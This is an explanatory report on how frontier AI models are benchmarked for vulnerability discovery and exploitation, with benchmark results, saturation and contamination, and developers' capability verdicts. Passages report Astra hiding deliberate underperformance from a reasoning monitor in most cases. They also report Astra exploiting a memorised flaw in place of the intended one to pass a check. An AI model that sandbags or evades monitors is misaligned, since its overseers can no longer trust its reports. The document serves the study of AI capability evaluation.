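Most CTFs and cyber ranges contain flaws that a designer planted. Since late 2024, developers have also tested models on accidental flaws in widely used software. These tests measure four abilities: reproducing a known flaw, finding an unknown one, turning a flaw into partial control of a program, and building a complete exploit.

Suppose a video player mishandles certain damaged files. To reproduce the flaw, a tester starts from a report and makes a file that triggers it, usually crashing the player. Finding the flaw means discovering it without a report. An attacker has partial control if the file makes the player do something the attacker chose, such as overwriting part of its memory. A complete exploit runs the attacker's commands on the computer of anyone who opens the file.

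Turning a crash into a complete exploit is often much harder than causing the crash, because operating systems and browsers have defences designed to stop crashes from being exploited. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is real and reachable, and that most earlier tests stopped at that stage.

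### Reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds errors by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs, a technique called fuzzing. The model receives a short description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the repair, typically nearly 390,000 lines, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts only if it crashes the old version and not the repaired one, which shows that it triggers this flaw rather than another.

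The best models of 2025 reproduced about a fifth of the flaws. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported scores of 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task. Mythos 5 scored 0.84 in June, and Anthropic dropped the test in July because it considered the test saturated. Some of the rise may come from better elicitation, since Wang and colleagues stopped each model after 100 steps and turned off extended reasoning for most of them. When they let GPT-5 reason at length, its score on 300 sampled tasks rose from 7.7% to 22.0%.

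The flaws are public, so models may have memorised some of them. Wang and colleagues compared four models' results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of them. However, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones, and with only 142 later flaws the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

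CyberGym scores are also a poor guide to how well models find flaws, because the model is given a description of roughly what is wrong. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% without one. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), tests models on finding, triggering and repairing 920 flaws.

### Finding unknown flaws

Zero-days, flaws that nobody knew about, are better evidence of discovery because a model cannot have memorised them. Google Project Zero (2024) announced what it believed was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The agent, Big Sleep, grew out of Glazunov and Brand's earlier work and ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's researchers gave it recent changes to the code of SQLite, a popular database program, and asked it to look for related problems the changes had not fixed. This is easier than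 searching a program with no starting point.

Google's Big Sleep agent found an input that crashed a test version of SQLite. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release. The crash came from an internal check that ordinary versions lack, and Google's researchers, not the agent, determined that the flaw would probably be exploitable in those versions. Google did not report that either the researchers or the agent had built an exploit, so the case is evidence only that the agent could find a flaw.

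Google's researchers then failed to find the same flaw with 150 processor-hours of fuzzing. They still thought that a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as their agent. The main existing fuzzing set-ups had missed the flaw because they left out the affected component or used an old version of it.

Models found zero-days more routinely in the next two years. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 projects without any descriptions, and confirmed 25 zero-days. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and that all of them were real. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues also used Opus 4.6 to find serious flaws in web applications, cryptography libraries and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

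Anthropic uses an internal test, also based on OSS-Fuzz, to compare how well its models find flaws without guidance. The model receives a fully patched program and has to find a flaw and use it to gain as much control as possible. The percentages below are shares of about 830 entry points, places where a fuzzer can feed input into a program.

| Model | Crash or better | Ability to write to memory, or better | Control of what the program runs |
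|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 18.2% | 0 targets |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 31.1% | 12 targets |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | – | 4 targets |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 32.4% | 13 targets |

Opus 5 crashed programs almost exactly as often as Mythos 5, but gained the highest level of control over far fewer. The system card for Opus 5 gives Opus 4.8's crash rate as 38.5%, but Anthropic had reported 61.5% a month earlier. The two figures add up to 100%, so the later card probably gives the share of targets that Opus 4.8 failed to crash.

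These rates would be much lower for software in general, because Anthropic chose entry points for which it already had inputs that caused crashes. In April, it had run Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points. The model caused around 600 crashes, a rate of less than 9%.

### The Firefox 147 test

Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in Firefox but very bad at exploiting them. Anthropic had it try several hundred times to exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs websites' code, and it built a working exploit only twice. After Mozilla fixed the flaws with the release of Firefox 148, Anthropic turned the experiment into a standard test on version 147, which still has them.

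The model receives 50 categories of crash, with examples that Opus 4.6 discovered. It works in a container with the JavaScript engine and a program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages. Anthropic tells it to start from a particular category and runs five trials for each, 250 in all. The model can look through all the crashes and must judge which might be exploitable. To succeed, it must read a secret and copy it to another directory, which a web page's code should never be able to do. A trial scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for a complete exploit.

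The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so an attacker with one of these exploits would still have to escape the sandbox before taking over a Firefox user's machine. The test also doesn't measure how well the model finds flaws, because the model is given the crashes at the start.

Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits and achieved partial control in 29 more attempts. Almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from, so Anthropic repeated the test without crashes from those bugs. Mythos Preview still outscored Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic published those scores only as a chart. Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs across both versions of the test, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

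Sonnet 4.6 scored higher after Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs. Anthropic read a few transcripts and suspected that the model had recognised those bugs as promising, wasted its effort on them, and explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone. If so, a low score may partly reflect a poor choice of target.

Anthropic later ran the original test on newer models, and ran Mythos Preview again for comparison.

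| Model | Complete exploits, of 250 trials | Partial control or better |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 (8.8%) | 68.8% |
| Opus 5 | 131 (52.4%) | 87.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 177 (70.8%) | – |
| Mythos 5 | 221 (88.4%) | 90.0% |

The models differ most in how often they turn partial control into a complete exploit. Opus 4.8 did so in about 13% of cases, Opus 5 in about 60%, and Mythos 5 in about 98%. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, where Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1% of the flaws and Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8%, so a developer that tested only reproduction would have thought these two models nearly equal.

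Anthropic concluded from the Firefox results that Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. The OSS-Fuzz results support that conclusion, but the Firefox results cannot, because Anthropic supplies the crashes in that test, so the models don't have to find them.

Mythos 5.1, a later version, achieved partial control or better in 98.4% of trials. Anthropic reports that it substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Scores on the Firefox test have little room left to improve. A score near 100% mainly shows that a model can reliably exploit a couple of weak bugs in an engine that lacks its usual protections.

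### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests exploitation on a much wider range of software. It uses 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. Academic researchers designed the test, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave advice and some help running it. The version Anthropic used in July has 869 tasks.

The model receives the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to retrieve a flag. It must do this through the described flaw, because old software often contains several flaws and exploiting an easier one would not show how dangerous the described one is. A second AI agent reads the record of each success and judges which flaw the model used.

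Most of the published results come from runs with standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. The table shows their main results.

| Model | Exploits through the intended flaw | Exploits through any flaw | Intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
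| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |

Standard defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's, so they are clearly still worth having. But 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits got past them, far more than Opus 4.6 managed with no defences in place. That count may understate what Mythos Preview can do, because it had only one attempt at each task.

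The gap between the two leading models depends on which exploits are counted. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% on exploits through the intended flaw, but by only 8% when exploits through any flaw count, as they would for an attacker. GPT-5.5 exploited more kernel flaws than Mythos Preview, 22 to 12, and Wang and colleagues regard the kernel tasks as an especially strong sign of advanced ability.

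Models are fairly reliable judges of whether an exploit succeeded, though the Claude models are the least reliable. Wang and colleagues had experts check 58 successful runs. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all of them, while Opus 4.6 accepted two exploits that used the wrong flaw. Anthropic used only a Claude judge for Mythos Preview, and if that judge was wrong as often as Opus 4.6, the score of 157 is about five too high. In July, Anthropic went further and had each model judge its own exploits.

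A model can also score low because it stops early or refuses to try. Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. It may sometimes have been right, because nobody has shown that every flaw in the set can be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. With OpenAI's normal safeguards on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit.

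Extra time helped Mythos Preview, the stronger model, more than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within half an hour and then almost stopped, even with six hours available, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Among later models, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 under the two-hour limit. Mythos 5.1 solved 264 of the 869 tasks, up from the previous best of 247. These gains are modest compared with the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

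### Mythos Preview's zero-days

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user told it to. They put the model in an isolated container with a program and asked it to find a vulnerability in that program. Separate copies started from different files so they would not all find the same bug, and another copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

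The examples show different combinations of the four abilities.

| Target | What Mythos Preview did |
|---|---|
| OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system | Found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely |
| FFmpeg, a video library | Found a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic thinks would be hard to exploit |
| A program that runs virtual machines | Found a flaw that gives limited access to the host's memory, but could not build a working exploit |
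| FreeBSD, an operating system | Found a 17-year-old flaw and built an exploit that gives full control over the internet |
| Linux, attacked remotely | Found several flaws but could not exploit any of them |
| Linux, attacked from an ordinary account | Combined up to four flaws to gain full privileges, in nearly a dozen cases |
| Browsers | Found flaws and gained partial control, which researchers then helped it extend |

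The FreeBSD exploit is the strongest public example because the model did everything after the initial request by itself. But it was an unusually easy case. Carlini and colleagues explain that the defences that normally block this kind of attack did not cover that piece of code. They say the exploits they could not yet publish were more sophisticated.

The working Linux exploits were usable only by an attacker who already had an account on the machine, and several thousand scans did not produce one that worked remotely. The browser exploits were partly the joint work of researchers and the model. In one case, they built on the model's partial control to create a web page that could take over a visitor's operating system.

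Carlini and colleagues also tested N-days. They gave the model 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of those. It sometimes referred to published exploits, so memory may have helped. This ability still matters a great deal to attackers. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days.

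Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This anecdote suggests that the model greatly increases what people without security expertise can do, but Anthropic does not say how many engineers tried or how often they got nothing.

### How Anthropic checks its finds

Models sometimes report flaws that do not exist. Reported memory errors are easy to check because researchers can run the program with a sanitizer, which stops the program and prints a report when it misuses memory. A complete exploit is even easier to check because testers can see whether it gives them control.

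Logic flaws are harder to confirm. If a login page lets someone in without a password, the program may never produce an error that a sanitizer would detect. A person has to understand what the page should do and compare that with what it does. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work for these flaws, which include many of those they found in web applications.

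Rating the severity of a flaw also requires judgement. Anthropic paid security contractors to review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. From this, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the remaining reports would include over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

That estimate assumes the 198 reports were typical. But Anthropic sends the most severe reports to its reviewers first, and less severe ones may be less accurate. The model's rating may also have influenced the reviewers if they saw it before making their own. The sample is good evidence that Mythos Preview finds many serious flaws, but weaker evidence that the total is in the thousands.

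### Secrecy before repair

Anthropic withheld most of its evidence in April because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic gives maintainers up to 90 days, plus another 45, before it releases the details. A flaw reported on the day of the announcement could have stayed secret until 20 August.

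In the meantime, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports and exploits. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that produces the same string. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use its hash to check that the report existed in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues admit, the hash proves nothing about what the report contains.

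When Anthropic announced its claim about every major operating system and browser, outsiders therefore had to take it largely on trust. The few flaws with published details were the simplest to exploit, according to Carlini and colleagues, so the public examples may understate the model's ability.

### Counting vulnerabilities

The number of crashes models cause can be many times larger than the number of new flaws behind them. In the CyberGym tests, models produced 759 inputs that crashed repaired versions of programs. Wang and colleagues tried these inputs on the latest versions, and 35 still caused crashes. They then removed duplicates, traced the causes and found nine previously unknown flaws.

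Exploit counts are also easy to misread. Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits are successful attempts, nearly all on the same two bugs. They show that the model is reliable, not that it found 181 different ways to break into Firefox.

The number of flaws a model finds also depends on how much its developer spends on the search. Anthropic ran its agent on OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The full set of runs also produced several dozen other findings, so neither figure accurately measures the cost of finding one serious flaw. A fair comparison between two models would give both the same programs and the same budget, as Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test roughly does.

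### What outside researchers found

The best outside support for Anthropic's claims about exploitation comes from people who examined individual exploits. Seunghyun Lee, a co-author of ExploitBench, another test of exploitation, studied an exploit that Mythos Preview had written for a known flaw in V8. Public exploits for this flaw worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee had discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee found no public information on the technique that the model could have copied.

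ExploitGym confirms that Mythos Preview was far better at exploitation than Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview. The comparison may have slightly favoured Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues write that all the models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions.

An independent security company showed that Opus 4.6 could exploit a flaw in FreeBSD with human guidance. Mythos Preview found and exploited the same flaw without guidance, which is an advance in autonomy. But a skilled attacker who already knew about the flaw would have gained less by using Mythos Preview instead of Opus 4.6 than the difference in their unaided scores suggests.

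## When cyber tests saturate

A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that testers can no longer tell them apart. In a formula common in test design, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)). A model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 3 solves about 95% of such tasks, and one whose ability exceeds it by 6 solves about 99.8%. On a test of 35 tasks, the two models would solve about 33 and 35, a gap that luck or a couple of faulty tasks could produce. If the tasks were harder by 3, the weaker model would solve half and the stronger one 95%.

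OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 has a real example. On AISI's expert-level CTFs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, each with a margin of error of about ten points. On AISI's 32-step corporate range, where both models had more room to improve, Sol completed the range in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

Tests can also saturate well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. That would make 95% the highest meaningful score, and Epoch AI suspects the true maximum is lower.

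Saturation matters for safety verdicts because a full score shows only that the model's ability exceeds what the test requires. The model could be slightly past OpenAI's High threshold or well past Critical. A low score, by contrast, can rule a danger out, because a model that fails at ordinary exploitation despite good tools and many attempts very probably can't break into hardened targets either.

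Even a low score rules out danger only if the testers elicited the model's full ability. OpenAI warned in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used". The model must also have been trying to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning detected this in fewer than 11% of cases, though it detected the same behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it concealed any hacking ability, but the result does make low scores from such models harder to trust.

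### The retired tests

In April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task on every attempt, Anthropic wrote that the test was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". The model had also saturated nearly all of Anthropic's other CTF-style tests, and the company was considering whether to keep reporting such results. It preferred CyberGym, but dropped that test too in July.

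OpenAI first tried to make its CTFs harder. For the GPT-5.6 card, it used 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%, so the new set was saturated in the first system card to report it. Selecting challenges this way makes the next model look somewhat better than it is, because GPT-5.3-Codex will have failed some of them through bad luck, but that can't explain a score this high. Even Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, passed the indicative threshold for High.

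By then, OpenAI needed to know whether its models were Critical, and CTFs could not show that. It relied on VulnLMP, an internal test in which a model spends days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and tries to exploit them. Sol found credible memory errors and sometimes gained partial control, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought the model was weakest at judging which leads deserved more work. It treated the result as evidence that Sol was High and not Critical.

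In September, OpenAI retired the CTFs, CVE-Bench and VulnLMP. It described the first two as saturated. VulnLMP was not saturated, since Sol had failed it two months earlier, and OpenAI said only that it was replacing the test with newer benchmarks and expert-led trials. OpenAI reported no VulnLMP result for Astra, its first Critical model, so readers can't compare Astra with its predecessor, Sol, on the test that had kept Sol below Critical. The expert-led trials used a real browser and a real operating system, but OpenAI reported no results for Sol under the same conditions.

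### How ExploitBench works

The most prominent of the newer benchmarks was *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), designed to measure how far a model gets when it fails to complete an exploit. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, so exploiting them takes more than beginner's skill.

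Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into sixteen steps. The important boundary is V8's sandbox, which encloses the memory holding a web page's objects so that a flaw in V8 does not immediately endanger the rest of the program.

| Stage | Steps | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Run the function and the lines that the patch changed |
| Trigger it | 3 | Make the flawed version crash or misbehave where the repaired one does not |
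| Gain control inside the sandbox | 4 | Locate and forge objects, and read and write the sandbox's memory |
| Gain control outside the sandbox | 5 | Find three hidden regions of memory, and read and write anywhere in the program |
| Take over the program | 2 | Redirect what it runs, then run the attacker's own code |

An automated checker verifies every step, without a human or AI judge. To test whether a model can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the checker puts a random number there, and the model must report it. To prove code execution, the model must change the name of the target program's main thread to a random string, which a web page's code cannot normally do. The checker runs each exploit three times with different memory layouts and gives credit only if all three runs succeed.

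The May 2026 results show why the intermediate steps are useful. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt.

| Flaws on which the model could | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gain some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gain some control outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Run its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

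A test that measured only whether the models could cause crashes would have put Mythos Preview moderately ahead of the other two. The models differed much more in their ability to escape the sandbox. GPT-5.5 did use one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley connected it to OpenAI's Codex program.

OpenAI summarises ExploitBench as a single percentage. It counts the steps a model has demonstrated on each flaw in five attempts, divides by sixteen, and averages over the 41 flaws. Code execution earns full credit for a flaw, even if the model skipped earlier steps. A model that completed every step inside the sandbox on every flaw but never escaped would score 9/16, or 56%, so a model can score fairly high without being able to take over V8.

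Before Astra, the leading models scored 73.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 74.2% (Mythos Preview) and 78.0% (Mythos 5) on ExploitBench, according to Penligent, a security vendor that reproduces OpenAI's figures. In September, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, which means it ran its own code at least once on all 41 tasks. Since this was already the maximum score, OpenAI could not use ExploitBench to find out how much more Astra could do with greater effort.

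Lee and Brumley had published the benchmark less than four months earlier. In *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*, the Center for AI Safety had welcomed the two new tests because they let researchers keep measuring progress after the previous generation of tests saturated.

### Contamination and the newer flaws

OpenAI thought contamination might have inflated Astra's score. A test is contaminated when a model's training data includes the answers or material close to them. The flaws used in ExploitBench are public, and people have written about how to exploit them.

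Lee and Brumley had made it hard to copy an old exploit word for word. Published exploits often contain memory addresses that are correct for only one run, and the checker changes the memory layout between runs. Models submitted 429 exploits with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. Lee and Brumley did see models recalling general techniques, as a human researcher would, and did not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

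Astra used its memory in a way that these precautions did not prevent. In one task, it had the description and patch for a flaw, CVE-2023-6702, but failed to build a working exploit from them. It then recalled a different known flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to take over V8. ExploitBench's check for code execution tests only whether the attacker's code ran, regardless of which flaw let it in. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to reject this kind of substitution. Lee and Brumley had thought their automatic checks made such a judge unnecessary, but Astra's result is a good reason to doubt that.

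Mythos Preview had written an unusually reliable exploit for the flaw that Astra failed to exploit, according to Cheng and colleagues. So Astra, which had a perfect overall score, did worse, at least in that attempt, than Mythos Preview, which had scored about 74%.

How much the substitution matters depends on the danger in question. Socket rightly calls it "weaker evidence of solving an unfamiliar problem". But a criminal attacking an out-of-date browser can use any flaw that works, so a good memory for known flaws is useful. It is much less useful for the zero-days in OpenAI's Critical threshold, since nobody has written about them yet.

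OpenAI built a private version of ExploitBench to reduce contamination. OpenAI says in its announcement of Astra that this version contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to another Penligent article.

The scores of 100% and 39% probably measure different things, so contamination may not account for all of the fall. OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of code execution. Counting how many of the 20 flaws a model exploited at least once would give a multiple of 5%, so 39% is more likely an average over repeated attempts. A model with a 39% chance of success on every attempt would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five tries. The true figure would be lower because flaws differ in difficulty, but the method of counting could still explain a large part of the fall.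 The newer flaws may also be harder. OpenAI could separate these effects by scoring both sets the same way.

The private set is better evidence of the difference between the two models. Astra's rate there was more than three times Sol's. A lead that large was impossible on the public set, where Sol scored 78.5% under the September rules. Astra's exploits on the private set also used two zero-days, which it cannot have memorised.

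Training data from after August 2026 may include the refreshed test's flaws too, so OpenAI will have to keep replacing them, and scores from different editions will not be strictly comparable. Outsiders cannot run the test while it remains private.

### What replaced the old evidence

For Astra, OpenAI combined four public benchmarks, two internal ones, expert-led trials and outside testing by Irregular. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic emphasises ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 and the internal test based on OSS-Fuzz. This evidence is closer to real attacks than CTFs were, but most of it is harder to repeat.

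The public benchmarks are the easiest tests to repeat, though OpenAI changed how it ran three of them between the launches of GPT-5.6 and Astra. It adjusted ExploitBench's scoring rule, kept ExploitGym offline and removed its time limit, and added a more careful AI grader to SEC-bench Pro. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find 183 flaws in JavaScript engines from broad hints. The figures below come from Penligent's two copies of OpenAI's results.

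| Test | Sol, at its own launch | Sol, at Astra's launch | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 71.2% | 79.1% | 85.4% |

Astra's SEC-bench Pro score and the one OpenAI first published for Sol are 14 points apart, but the gap between the two models under the same grader was 6 points.

ExploitGym may be closer to saturation than Astra's score of 42.4% suggests. Its designers told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of its flaws allow code execution with the standard defences off. If the true figure is 65%, Astra has solved about two thirds of the solvable tasks.

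A cyber test can saturate even when it is protected from contamination. SRE-Bench asks models to reverse engineer software that the benchmark's designers wrote privately, so no solutions can be in the training data. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, according to the first OpenAI system card to include the test.

Harder tests also cost more to run. Lee and Brumley report that each attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, or about $25,000 for three attempts at every flaw. The same number of attempts by Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, cost about $100 in total.

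Testing models on current software keeps them from relying on memorised answers, but the software changes. Sandbox Bench, one of OpenAI's internal tests, has 22 challenges, and all but one involve zero-days. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected programs until their maintainers can fix them, so nobody else can check the result. The fixes will eventually make the challenges obsolete.

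Irregular's FrontierCyber also uses current products, including phones and cloud databases. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and none of the seven hardest, so the test is far from saturated. But the set of challenges varies with the devices Irregular has available, and Sol solved 19 of 197 in July and 34 of 226 in September. Outside testers are valuable because they have less interest in a favourable verdict, but here the public has to rely on a summary in the developer's system card.

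Expert-led trials come closest to testing for the danger that the Critical threshold describes, but they are the hardest to repeat. OpenAI reported on one browser and one operating system, and withheld their names. A single success proves that an attack is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would succeed. These trials have nevertheless become central to OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced that the company could not rule out that Astra meets the Critical threshold, cited expert assessments alongside test results.

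Anthropic also looks at trends and asks its staff for their views. For Mythos Preview, it combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index of general ability and checked whether progress had sped up. The recent rate of progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Saturation weakens trend measures too. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the estimate of its ability was especially uncertain.

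Staff opinion is even harder to reproduce. Anthropic asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could already replace a junior researcher, and one said yes. The company suspected this person would have changed their mind after discussing what the question meant, but did not hold that discussion. It acknowledged that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results".

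The admission applies to Anthropic's assessments in general, and the survey was about AI research. Cyber assessments depend less on opinion because testers can check whether an exploit works, but testers still need judgement to choose targets and to decide what counts as "hardened" or "many".

### Was Mythos Preview exceptional?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public test of exploitation was hard enough to measure the model's ability, according to Cheng and colleagues. Anthropic instead described the zero-days the model had found and exploited. Sceptics soon pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many cyber tests, and that its general release had not led to a catastrophe.

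Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion over how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5. First, testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5 and the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. AISI's results on its corporate range fit this explanation, since GPT-5.5 eventually equalled the first version that AISI tested, but not the newer one. Second, many of the tests comparing the April version with GPT-5.5 were saturated, meaning they were too easy to show a difference between the two.

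Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into an index. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a single scale, so it can compare models that took different tests. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

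The intervals overlap slightly, so the index alone leaves some doubt about the size of the gap between the two models. A real gap in exploitation is very likely, because on ExploitBench Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws to run its own code, while GPT-5.5 did so with one at most. The index also depends on which tests go into it. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's own SCONE-bench, which tests theft from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). But Epoch AI left out Mythos Preview's three completions of AISI's industrial range because AISI had not published the model's average progress there.

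Anthropic was seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over its competitors was shorter. In late June, less than three months after the April announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much output. ExploitBench is only one test, but the result suggests that Sol was also ahead of the old trend, or that the trend had become steeper.

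It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was exceptional at finding flaws. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public test of this ability, so it looked at vulnerability records from 21 organisations. The number of serious flaws in April was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

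Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and reported four others that were not real. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview searched better than earlier tools. Curl is only one program, though, and an unusually well-checked one, so even a better tool may have had little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from making fewer false reports and judging more accurately which flaws were serious.

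## Forecasting and declaring High capability

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI began treating a model as High in cybersecurity without concluding that it had reached that threshold. A developer can make four statements about a capability threshold: a model is below it, a model may reach it soon, the developer cannot rule out that a model has reached it, or a model has reached it.

"Cannot rule out" is easy to misread because it describes the evidence rather than the model. A developer can honestly say it whether it sees a 10% or a 90% chance that its model has High capability. The table gives the dates of the earliest clear cyber verdicts of each kind from OpenAI and Google.

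| Statement | OpenAI, on High | Google, on its Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | August 2024, GPT-4o | 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| May reach it soon | December 2025, coming models | 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Cannot rule it out | February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | None by February 2026 |
| Has reached it | July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | None by February 2026 |

### Google's alert threshold

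Gemini 2.5 Pro appears twice in Google's column because Google's alert threshold is a kind of forecast. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the Critical Capability Level (CCL) before Google next assesses the risk. Google can therefore issue an alert about a model and still find it below the CCL.

It did so in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading model in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and for the slower, more thorough model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025). Google later said that these were the first models to reach the cyber alert threshold, and that it had confirmed neither met the CCL.

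Google's threat modelling helps explain how a model can do well on hard hacking tasks and still fall short. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms, and divided each into seven phases. For each attack, one or two experts estimated the cost of every phase and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

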